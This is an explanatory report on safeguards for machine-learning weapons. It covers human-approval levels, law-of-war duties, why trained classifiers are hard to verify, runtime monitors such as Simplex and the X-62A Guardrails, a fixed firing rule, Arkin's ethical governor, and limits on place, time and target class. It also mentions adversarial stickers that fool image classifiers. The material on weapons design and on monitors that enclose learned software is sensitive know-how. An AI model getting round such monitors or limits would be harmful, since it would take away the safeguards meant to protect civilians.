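# Human approval and fixed mission limits as safeguards for machine-learning weapons

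## What are machine-learning weapons, and what are the two safeguards?

A machine-learning weapon uses software trained on data to help recognise, track or attack targets. This software, called a learned component, might be an image classifier that labels a shape in a video frame as a tank, a lorry or nothing of interest. The developers collected labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly matched theirs, so no programmer had to write down what a tank looks like. Armed forces also use learned components in targeting aids, which are separate from the weapon and propose or rank targets for people to approve, but do not fire.

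Weapons that fire without a person choosing each target existed before machine-learning weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Such weapons have mostly attacked missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari, a professor of international law, expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places. Governments are also pushing for this wider use. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to supply drones and other autonomous systems across the US military, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

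The obvious risk is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. Two safeguards are meant to keep such attacks rare. The first is a person who approves or supervises attacks. The second is a set of mission constraints, which limit the place, time, target class and number of attacks. Ordinary code or hardware enforces these limits without relying on a learned component.

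### One attack, from detection to firing

Suppose a battalion expects enemy armour on a road and has a drone overhead. For targets that appear too late for advance planning, military doctrine divides an attack into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

*Find* means noticing that something is there, such as a warm shape on the road. A learned detector can scan video for such shapes. Project Maven, a US programme, does roughly this by running computer vision over drone footage and satellite images. *Fix* means working out where the shape is and what it is. A classifier can compare it with a target profile, the set of sensed features that a weapon treats as marking a target. *Track* means following the same object as it moves, passes behind trees and comes out beside other vehicles. Learned software can do this too.

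*Target* is the step where somebody decides whether to attack, with what and when, and it includes the legal checks. Software can rank possible targets or look for supporting evidence. According to reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it generates an alert. *Engage* covers firing the weapon and any steering of the munition in flight. After the strike, the unit gathers what intelligence it can from it (*exploit*) and works out what it hit (*assess*).

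So a learned component can be used at any step, although according to Sari no existing system automates the whole process of selecting targets. The step matters because an error at one step carries through to the later ones. If a classifier labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher at the fix step, the tracker and the missile may both work correctly, and their precision makes them more likely to hit the lorry.

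Military staffs take more time over targets they know about well in advance. NATO planners check the intelligence, review whether the target is lawful and put it on a list. The crew that carries out the attack must still confirm that the target it has found is the one on the list.

### The commander and the gunner

A tank crew separates two jobs that the word "targeting" runs together. The commander looks for threats, decides that a particular vehicle is hostile and worth a round, and gives the order. The gunner lays the sight on the vehicle, holds the aim while both tanks move, and fires. Both jobs take skill, but the authority to attack this vehicle and not that one sits with the commander. (The division is not perfectly clean. The gunner is also looking through a good sight and can call out that the target is friendly.)

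An AI gunner tracks, aims and fires, or steers a munition to impact, after a person has chosen the target or the area. A targeting aid searches for and sorts possible targets, but the commander still gives the order to attack. A weapon is autonomous if software both chooses the target and carries out the attack, without a person ordering an attack on that particular target.

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

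That definition depends mostly on the word "select". The Department of Defense uses it to mean identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. If an officer orders an attack on the column now crossing the bridge, the officer has selected the target, and a weapon that does all the tracking, aiming and timing from then on is only semi-autonomous. If the officer instead orders an attack on any tank of a certain model that appears in the valley this afternoon, the weapon selects the target and is considered autonomous. An AI gunner can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether its commander picked a target or an area.

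Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, so the crew may have no chance to confirm what the seeker has found. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews rely on procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. In effect, the classification depends on crews carefully controlling where and when the seeker switches on.

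### In, on and off the loop

Three terms are usually used to describe the human role. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a person *on the loop* can stop attacks under way. When humans are *off the loop*, nobody has any part after the weapon is activated. These terms are useful but imprecise, since "in the loop" covers both an officer who finds the target unaided and one who presses a button when a box on a screen turns red.

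Amoroso and Tamburrini give a finer scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. They adapted the scale from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, mainly changing levels 4 and 5. The last column below matches their levels to the common terms.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Common term |
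|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects nothing | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| L4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | On the loop |
| L5 | Selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation | Has no further part | Off the loop |

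Moving from L2 to L3 makes it much easier for a person to decide without thinking. At L2 the person has to compare candidates, which requires some thought about each, while at L3 they only answer yes or no to one proposal.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as examples of L4. A weapon at L4 is still an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. Supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

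### Three duties under the law of armed conflict

Whatever the level, the law of armed conflict binds the people who plan or decide on an attack. Three of its duties matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives, and never make civilians or civilian objects the target.
- **Proportionality.** Do not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
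- **Precautions in attack.** Take all feasible care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target really is a military objective.

The duty to verify a target is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and is also customary law. Sari explains that verification must come before the proportionality judgement because proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives. This order is difficult to follow with autonomous weapons because an officer who has chosen a class of target and an area does not yet have a particular vehicle to verify. Lawyers disagree about whether the officer can complete verification before launch.

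Even a classifier that never mislabelled a vehicle would meet only part of the first duty, because identifying a tank doesn't establish that it is a lawful target. Its crew may be trying to surrender, for example. Proportionality is even further from what a tank classifier measures, since it depends on who else is nearby and on what destroying the tank would achieve.

### Why a trained classifier is harder to verify than a rule

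Real classifiers do mislabel vehicles, and it is hard to establish how often they will. A hand-written rule is easier to check. According to the ICRC, many air-defence systems use a rule that tells them to fire if an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a specific trajectory. An engineer can read that rule, see that the result depends on a few measured quantities, and test values just inside and just outside each threshold. If the rule is wrong, someone can find and correct the faulty line of code.

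A trained classifier has no such line. Its output depends on many numbers set during training, and typically no single one of them means "has a turret". The developers know what data they supplied, but not exactly what the software learned from it. It might have learned to recognize the shape of the hull, or the muddy fields where most of the tank photographs were taken.

Testing everything is out of the question. Take a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel. The number of possible images is

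$$256^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{24{,}082}.$$

Testers can try a classifier on only a sample of possible images, so they can only estimate its error rate. If it makes no errors on $n$ randomly drawn test images, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 images without an error would support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000. This limit holds only for images drawn from the same source as the test set. Snow, smoke, a different camera or a new type of vehicle can each create conditions in which nobody has evidence of how well the classifier works.

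War makes this worse because the enemy wants the classifier to fail. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software classify it as a speed-limit sign. Few people on city streets try to fool cars, but the user of a weapon has to assume that someone on the battlefield is always trying to fool it.

Hand-written rules don't make a weapon safe. The ICRC distinguishes between predicting how a device will work and predicting what will happen when someone uses it. An anti-personnel mine explodes under more than a certain weight. Engineers can verify this simple rule thoroughly, but nobody can say who will step on the mine or when. Learned components leave that uncertainty in place and add uncertainty about how the device itself will work.

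The mine also shows that "autonomous" and "machine-learning" are separate properties. Existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules in 2019, when the ICRC cited a count of 49 of them by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Conversely, a missile with a sophisticated learned tracker is not autonomous if a person chose its target.

### What each safeguard offers

A human approver brings knowledge that nobody put into the training data. A person can recognise a white flag, or realise that an apparent convoy is a funeral procession, and can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a judgment that training labels don't include. But approval is only useful if the approver has time, information beyond the machine's own output, and some willingness to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking,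 makes disagreement less likely. A remote approver also needs a working radio link, which enemies can jam.

Mission constraints have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to human approval. Before launch, the commander sets an area, a time window, a permitted class of target and a maximum number of attacks, and ordinary code blocks any attack that would break one of these limits. Engineers can check that code much as they check the air-defence rule. Fatigue does not affect it, and it can keep working when the radio link fails. Forces already rely heavily on similar restrictions when they use older autonomous weapons. The ICRC found that forces mostly switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods, at sea or around military bases, and against objects and vehicles only.

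Within these limits, though, the code does not make the classifier more accurate. If the classifier labels a bus as a tank, the weapon can attack the bus as long as it is in the permitted area at the permitted hour. Ordinary code can also limit the target class by refusing to fire at anything not labelled "tank", but if the learned component supplies the label, that limit is only as reliable as the classifier. To count fully as a mission constraint, the limit on target class would have to depend on something that ordinary code can check without relying on the classifier.

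The mission limits cap the damage that wrong labels can do, and the human approver is meant to catch the wrong labels that fall inside those limits. The approver is far from certain to catch them, because someone who looks at the same blurred image, already labeled "tank", may well make the same mistake as the classifier. Each safeguard could also weaken the other, if commanders set wider limits because an approver is watching, or approvers check less carefully because the limits are there.

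At L5 no person approves attacks, so the fixed mission limits are the only safeguard of the two that remains. Experts disagree about whether a commander who set those limits still has meaningful human control. They also disagree about how much people must understand, decide and be able to stop before an attack counts as theirs.

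## How can fixed rules enclose a learned component?

Runtime assurance is a way to run complex software that engineers cannot fully verify. A simple monitor, which they can verify, watches the complex software and overrides it when it is about to break a rule.

The monitor can also check a human pilot's flying. Since 2014 some US F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly nine g over Arizona in May 2016. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

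### What happens at each step

With a learned component in the pilot's place, the system repeats a short cycle for as long as it runs:

1. The learned component proposes an action, such as a turn to the left.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the aircraft.
3. The monitor tests the prediction against fixed rules, such as a minimum altitude.
4. If the prediction passes, a switch lets the action through unchanged. If it fails, the switch hands control to a simple fallback, such as levelling the wings and climbing.

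The test is harder than it looks, because an aircraft can obey every rule now and still be certain to break one in a few seconds. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes will save it. The monitor therefore has to check that the fallback would still work. A car that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$, so at distance $d$ from the wall it is safe only if

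$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}.$$

At 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second), the car needs about 125 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The monitor has to intervene before the remaining distance falls below that.

Engineers can work out that boundary in advance for a car. For an aircraft the calculation is often too hard, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the state the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action only if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a maneuver the aircraft can safely continue, such as flying in a level circle.

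The big attraction is that the guarantee holds whatever the learned component proposes. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback once, and don't have to repeat that work when somebody retrains the neural network. (Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. They see runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence, and no replacement for it.)

The guarantee depends on the monitor's inputs. If the navigation unit failed and wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Its designers added checks for faulty data, and when a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS disengages and leaves the pilot flying. That default is sensible with a pilot in the cockpit, but a weapon needs the opposite default because disengaging would leave the learned component in control.

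People also have to leave the monitor switched on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their list of requirements. That order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have turned it off. In 1995 researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Gun crews would presumably also turn off a monitor that blocked a lot of good shots.

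### From Simplex to shielding

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. In Simplex, a decision module switches between an advanced controller, which performs well but has no proof of safety, and a plain baseline controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the inventors of Simplex wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. Simplex was only later used with neural networks.

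In the traditional version, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the baseline controller doesn't need this certification if the decision module checks its output at run time. Broadly, the baseline controller computes an escape path and the decision module tests it. If the path fails, the vehicle can keep to the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

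Simplex has also reached industry standards, including one from ASTM for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The approach remains relevant even as neural networks improve. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and uses Simplex during operation to guard against what verification misses.

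Reinforcement learning software learns by trying actions and scoring the results, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed a "shield" that can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it monitors the learner's choices and overwrites only the unsafe ones. Either way, someone has to supply a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe.

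*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much that model matters. In one example, a simulated agent crosses a grid of squares with slippery ground and lava. A program generates a complete model of the grid, and the shielding tool uses it once, before training starts, to compute the risk of ending up in the lava. A second grid contains an opponent that tries to catch the agent. There the shield assumes the worst about how the opponent will move, so the agent can concentrate on its task and doesn't have to learn evasion by getting caught. This is a good result, but no one has a complete list of the positions and moves possible on a battlefield.

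### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Machine-learning agents flew the aircraft, first in defensive manoeuvres and then in dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this period.

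Changing that much software would normally require repeating a lot of safety work. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with avoiding that work, which let the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours. The inventors of Simplex had a similar use in mind.

The engineers also kept the tests narrow. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) is a safety analysis for a planned flight test of a neural-network controller, with the X-62A as a candidate aircraft. Two aircraft would fly in formation within a fixed band of altitude, with no enemy interference and every scenario planned beforehand. Some tests of the collision and boundary limits would replace the neural network with a scripted controller, so that engineers could test the monitor without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

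Work on limits for this aircraft then moved from simulation to flight. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and a monitor had to steer it away. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on the real aircraft in September 2024. Their monitor, called Guardrails, enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position. It blends the pilot's command with the fallback command, where Simplex would switch abruptly from one to the other:

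$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}.$$

Here $h$ is the remaining safety margin and $\beta$ sets how sharply the monitor reacts. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the fallback has full control. For the position limit, the fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees.

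A human pilot flew all fourteen test scenarios and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two. Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes, although the measured load in the acceleration test exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the aircraft's controls lag slightly behind the commands, so a real limit needs a margin. A pilot trying to break the limits is a tough test, but a neural network could still produce abrupt sequences of commands that no human would.

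None of these flights tested whether software can recognise a target. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The limits in these tests applied to quantities that ordinary instruments can measure, such as altitude, position and acceleration.

### Separate software for flying and for the mission

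The Air Force has since moved towards more ordinary aircraft. In 2026 it flew AI-controlled F-16s from a project called VENOM. DARPA says the engineers automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software".

The U.S. Air Force's new uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are designed to fly missions alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI write "mission autonomy" software for these jets. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* lists mission autonomy and flight autonomy as separate software, which the aircraft makers must integrate under a government-owned standard called A-GRA. Open Arsenal's summary page, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says this arrangement allows an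 AI pilot to be updated independently of the aircraft's safety-critical flight software.

Sources differ slightly on how far this has progressed in flight. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports a February 2026 flight in which Collins's mission software worked with the YFQ-42A's own flight control system. That month, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* described flight testing as under way with both software companies. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, Shield AI said it expected to start flights on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months". Open Arsenal also lists a YFQ-44A flight that began under Shield AI's software and switched to Anduril's in mid-air.

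The split looks a lot like Simplex, but the Air Force's stated reasons for it are mostly about buying software. In Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the officer in charge of fighter procurement says it proves the service is not locked into a single vendor. The split also has a safety benefit, because well-checked flight software can stop a new AI pilot from flying into a hill. But the mission software could still mistake a tractor for a tank, and guarding against that error requires another set of fixed checks between the mission software and the trigger.

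### The firing rule

The checks fit into one rule. The weapon may attack only if

$$(p \in A) \;\wedge\; (t_1 \le t \le t_2) \;\wedge\; (c \in L) \;\wedge\; (q \ge \theta) \;\wedge\; (n < N) \;\wedge\; V,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The terms are:

- $p$ is the position of the proposed attack and $A$ is the permitted area.
- $t$ is the time now, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the permitted window.
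- $c$ is the class of the target and $L$ is the list of permitted classes.
- $q$ is the classifier's confidence in its label and $\theta$ is the minimum confidence allowed.
- $n$ is the number of attacks so far and $N$ is the cap.
- $V$ is true if the weapon holds a valid authorisation.

Suppose an officer allows up to three attacks on tanks in a valley between 14:00 and 15:00, each requiring a classification confidence of at least 0.9. At 14:40, after one attack, the learned component proposes a second on something in the valley that it labels "tank" with confidence 0.94. If the authorisation is valid, the proposal passes every check, but at 15:01 it would fail because the permitted period has ended.

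The rule joins its checks with "and", so a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another. For example, it forbids an attack on a target ten metres outside the area, even at a confidence of 0.999. A system that added the results together could let high confidence offset the target's location. Because every check must pass, adding another can only remove attacks from the set that the rule allows.

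Each check has three possible results: pass, fail and no answer. A check can return no answer if, for example, the weapon has lost its satellite signal or its clock has reset. The code must treat "no answer" as "fail", so that the weapon attacks only if every check passes.

A weapon authorised to attack until a fixed time can keep attacking after it loses its radio link. If the operator must instead renew the authorisation every few minutes, attacks stop soon after the link is lost. Both designs obey the rule, but only the second lets the commander stop attacks without sending a command.

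Restricting when a weapon fires is in one respect easier than restricting how an aircraft flies, because every failure in the firing rule leads to the same fallback, which is to hold fire. An aircraft always has to do something, and its safety rules can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which an aircraft might have to cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. But a monitor can't stop an unguided shell once it has left the barrel, so the checks have to come immediately before firing.

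A warship that holds fire against an incoming missile may sink, so its crew has a reason to set generous limits. Much therefore depends on who sets them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reports that on ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares "packages" of automated behaviour before each deployment, and the captain can then activate them.

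### Which checks still work when the classifier is wrong?

The six checks look alike in the formula, but they get their values from very different places.

| Check | Source of the value | If the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Navigation and aiming instruments | Still works |
| Time | Clock | Still works |
| Number of attacks | Counter on the firing mechanism | Still works |
| Authorisation | Stored order | Still works |
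| Class | Classifier's label | Passes any wrong label that is on the list |
| Confidence | Classifier's score | Passes any wrong label with a high score |

Even if the classifier called everything a tank with total confidence, the weapon in the valley could make no more than three attacks, all inside the valley and between 14:00 and 15:00. Engineers can guarantee these limits without knowing anything about the classifier, just as Auto GCAS doesn't rely on the pilot being awake. They can't guarantee that any of the attacks would hit a tank.

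The class check can't correct a wrong label because fixed code has nothing to compare the label with. It still blocks the attack when the classifier correctly labels an ambulance, which a decent classifier will often do.

A confidence threshold blocks attacks when the classifier's own score is low, which should remove some mistakes. But the score comes from the same software and the same image as the classification, and neural networks can give high scores to wrong answers about things unlike their training data. The number of mistakes a threshold removes depends on the classifier's error rates.

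The independent checks can also fail, but for different reasons. An enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, and a clock can drift. Designers can also accidentally make a check depend on a learned component. If a learned tracker supplies the target's coordinates for the position check, a tracking error could put an attack outside the permitted area. The position check is independent only if other instruments establish where the shot will land.

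Running several copies of the same classifier wouldn't provide much of an independent check on target class, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies Simplex to perception, explains that different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduce these shared failures. For instance, a radar might measure an object's size, and ordinary code could block an attack on anything too small to be a tank. This check would catch a motorcycle labeled "tank" but miss a large tractor with the same label.

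The comparison with aviation starts to fail here. To avoid a collision, a monitor mostly needs to detect that something is in the way, and it doesn't matter much what. A weapon's monitor has to identify the object and determine whether it is legally a military objective. Instruments can measure size, speed and heat, but not whether a lorry is carrying shells or furniture.

### The ethical governor

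The most ambitious attempt to put such judgements into fixed rules is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. According to Communications of the ACM, it grew out of a project he proposed to the US Army Research Office in 2006. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within bounds. Arkin's version sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

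The governor stores the laws of war and the orders for a particular mission as logical statements. It permits an attack only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions and at least one order requires it. If an attack meets both conditions, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that limits harm to civilians. It compares the expected harm with a five-point scale of military necessity. At level 2 the governor accepts low collateral damage and rejects medium, while at level 5 it accepts even high collateral damage. Arkin and his students stressed that these values were hypothetical.

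The governor was tested on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside the permitted area, but the governor blocks the attack because a rule forbids attacks near cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor allows that risk because the necessity level permits some civilian harm.

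The main objection is that the governor's inputs already contain the legal judgement. Its conditions cover whether the drone has properly distinguished the target from civilians and whether the target has surrendered or is wounded, and its comparison of harms needs a number for military necessity. Applying the logic to these inputs is easy, but a lawyer would say that supplying them is the hard part. In the convoy scenario, whoever filled in the necessity table decided how much civilian harm was acceptable before anyone saw the taxi.

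Arkin stated as a major assumption that machines would eventually distinguish targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty, and he built the governor to act on that information. The assumption is reasonable for a research prototype, but it leaves the governor with the same weakness as the class check. If the perception software labels a wedding party as enemy soldiers, the governor will apply its rules about enemy soldiers to the guests.

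The governor does have some advantages. People can read its rules and argue about them, and when it blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible. Some of its rules also need very little judgement at the moment of attack. The cemetery rule, for instance, depended on how close the target was to a cultural landmark. If instruments other than the classifier supply the target's position, ordinary code can compare it with a list of protected sites and block an attack too close to one, even if the classifier is wrong about the soldiers. Such a list is an ordinary mission constraint, and a weapon can use one without the rest of the governor.

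## What can limits on place, time, target class and number of attacks each prevent?

A list of protected sites is one of many restrictions that can work without a better classifier. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sort these restrictions into three kinds:

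- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its target types, its area and period of operation, and the force it can apply. They also cover what it does when something fails.
- **Control of the environment** keeps civilians away from the weapon, for example with fences, exclusion zones or radio warnings to ships and aircraft.
- **Human supervision** lets a person watch the weapon, step in and switch it off.

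Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or where, or when. Each mission limit narrows the possibilities.

Boulanin and colleagues think that every foreseeable use needs a combination of the three kinds of control. Landmines show what can happen without such a combination. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. These did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The three kinds can partly make up for one another. For example, if the enemy jams the radio link, supervision stops and the limits on the weapon have to be tighter.

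### Place and time

Israel's Harpy is a small uncrewed aircraft that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the crew sets the Harpy's permitted attack area before launch. The aircraft then flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, and switches on its radar-detecting seeker only when it arrives. The original Harpy has no mode in which a person approves the attack.

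The limit on place stops the Harpy from attacking a civilian airport's radar twenty kilometres outside the permitted area, even if the radar's signal looks exactly like that of an air-defence radar. It does not protect an airport radar inside the area.

A limit on time prevents attacks based on old information. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can stay in the air for nine hours. A commander may have good reason to think the area is free of civilians at launch, but much less reason nine hours later. Boulanin and colleagues argue that weapons that operate for long periods need tighter limits on everything else.

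Place and time also affect each other. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes. The crew fired it towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. For a ship with top speed $v$ and a time $t$ since launch, that area is

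$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

A ship that can travel at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within about 1,080 after twenty. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other ships the missile might encounter.

Similar worries ended LOCAAS, a US project to build a small flying weapon that would hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, the tests were successful, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. Fuel is also a poor time limit. When its search area was closer, LOCAAS arrived with more fuel and could search for longer, whereas a limit set by a clock is the same at any distance.

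Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, an anti-armour missile, can also search an assigned area. SIPRI reports that the operator has to judge beforehand whether friendly forces or civilians might be there, and sets an altitude and a minimum flight time. The missile flies to the area before it starts to search. The minimum flight time presumably helps protect friendly troops near the launch point, because the missile can't select their vehicles as targets before it starts searching.

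Restricting where the seeker may search does not fully restrict where the missile may hit, because a seeker near the edge of the search area could detect a vehicle well outside it. To keep attacks inside the area, the weapon must also check the target's position.

### Why the permitted area has to shrink

Any check on position depends on measurements that contain errors. If the instruments show a target 20 metres inside the boundary but are off by 30 metres, the target may be outside it. The code therefore has to use a smaller area than the commander drew.

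Suppose the typical error is 30 metres and the designers choose a margin of three times that. The weapon may then attack only if the target's measured position is at least 90 metres inside every edge. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 metres, a target outside a given edge will appear to be that far inside it in fewer than about one in 700 measurements.

The margin takes a strip off every side. In a square with sides of length $s$, an error of $e$ and a margin of $k$ times the error leave a fraction

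$$\left(1 - \frac{2ke}{s}\right)^2$$

of the area. The next table applies this to a square one kilometre on each side, with $k = 3$.

| Typical error | Margin inside every edge | Share of the area left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 90 m | 67% |
| 60 m | 180 m | 41% |
| 100 m | 300 m | 16% |
| 167 m | about 500 m | None |

As the weapon's navigation degrades, for instance because it has lost its satellite signal, the area in which it may attack shrinks towards the centre and then disappears. The weapon should abort by then, and preferably somewhat earlier, because it may need working navigation to reach a safe place to land or destroy itself.

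The margin only covers errors that the weapon can estimate. Jamming usually makes the estimated error grow, which widens the margin. But a fake satellite signal could put the weapon kilometres off course while the estimated error stays small. To detect this, the code needs to compare the satellite reading with a second instrument, such as one that tracks the weapon's own accelerations.

The margin also has to allow for the explosion. If fragments can injure people 60 metres away and a village begins at the edge of the area, the margin should be 150 metres instead of 90.

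Such precise limits on place would have meant little in the Second World War. According to CNAS, half of the American bombs dropped over Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from the target. A margin of three times that distance inside the boundary would be almost two miles wide, leaving nothing of most areas a commander might draw around a factory. Guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less, so a limit measured in metres is worth setting.

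### Target class

Phalanx, the ship's gun, defends a small zone and chooses its targets by how they move. According to SIPRI, its control system calculates whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx fires only at objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two limits, which the crew can adjust. These checks exclude a helicopter hovering nearby, because it is not getting closer, and an airliner passing to one side, because it is not going to hit the ship.

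These checks limit target class unusually well because they measure something close to the reason for the attack, which is that the object is about to hit the ship. But a friendly jet flying towards the ship at a similar speed could also pass them. Larger missile-defence systems often use a radio signal to request an aircraft's identity. SIPRI says that this is uncommon on short-range guns, and in practice it can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply could be an enemy, an airliner or one with a broken radio.

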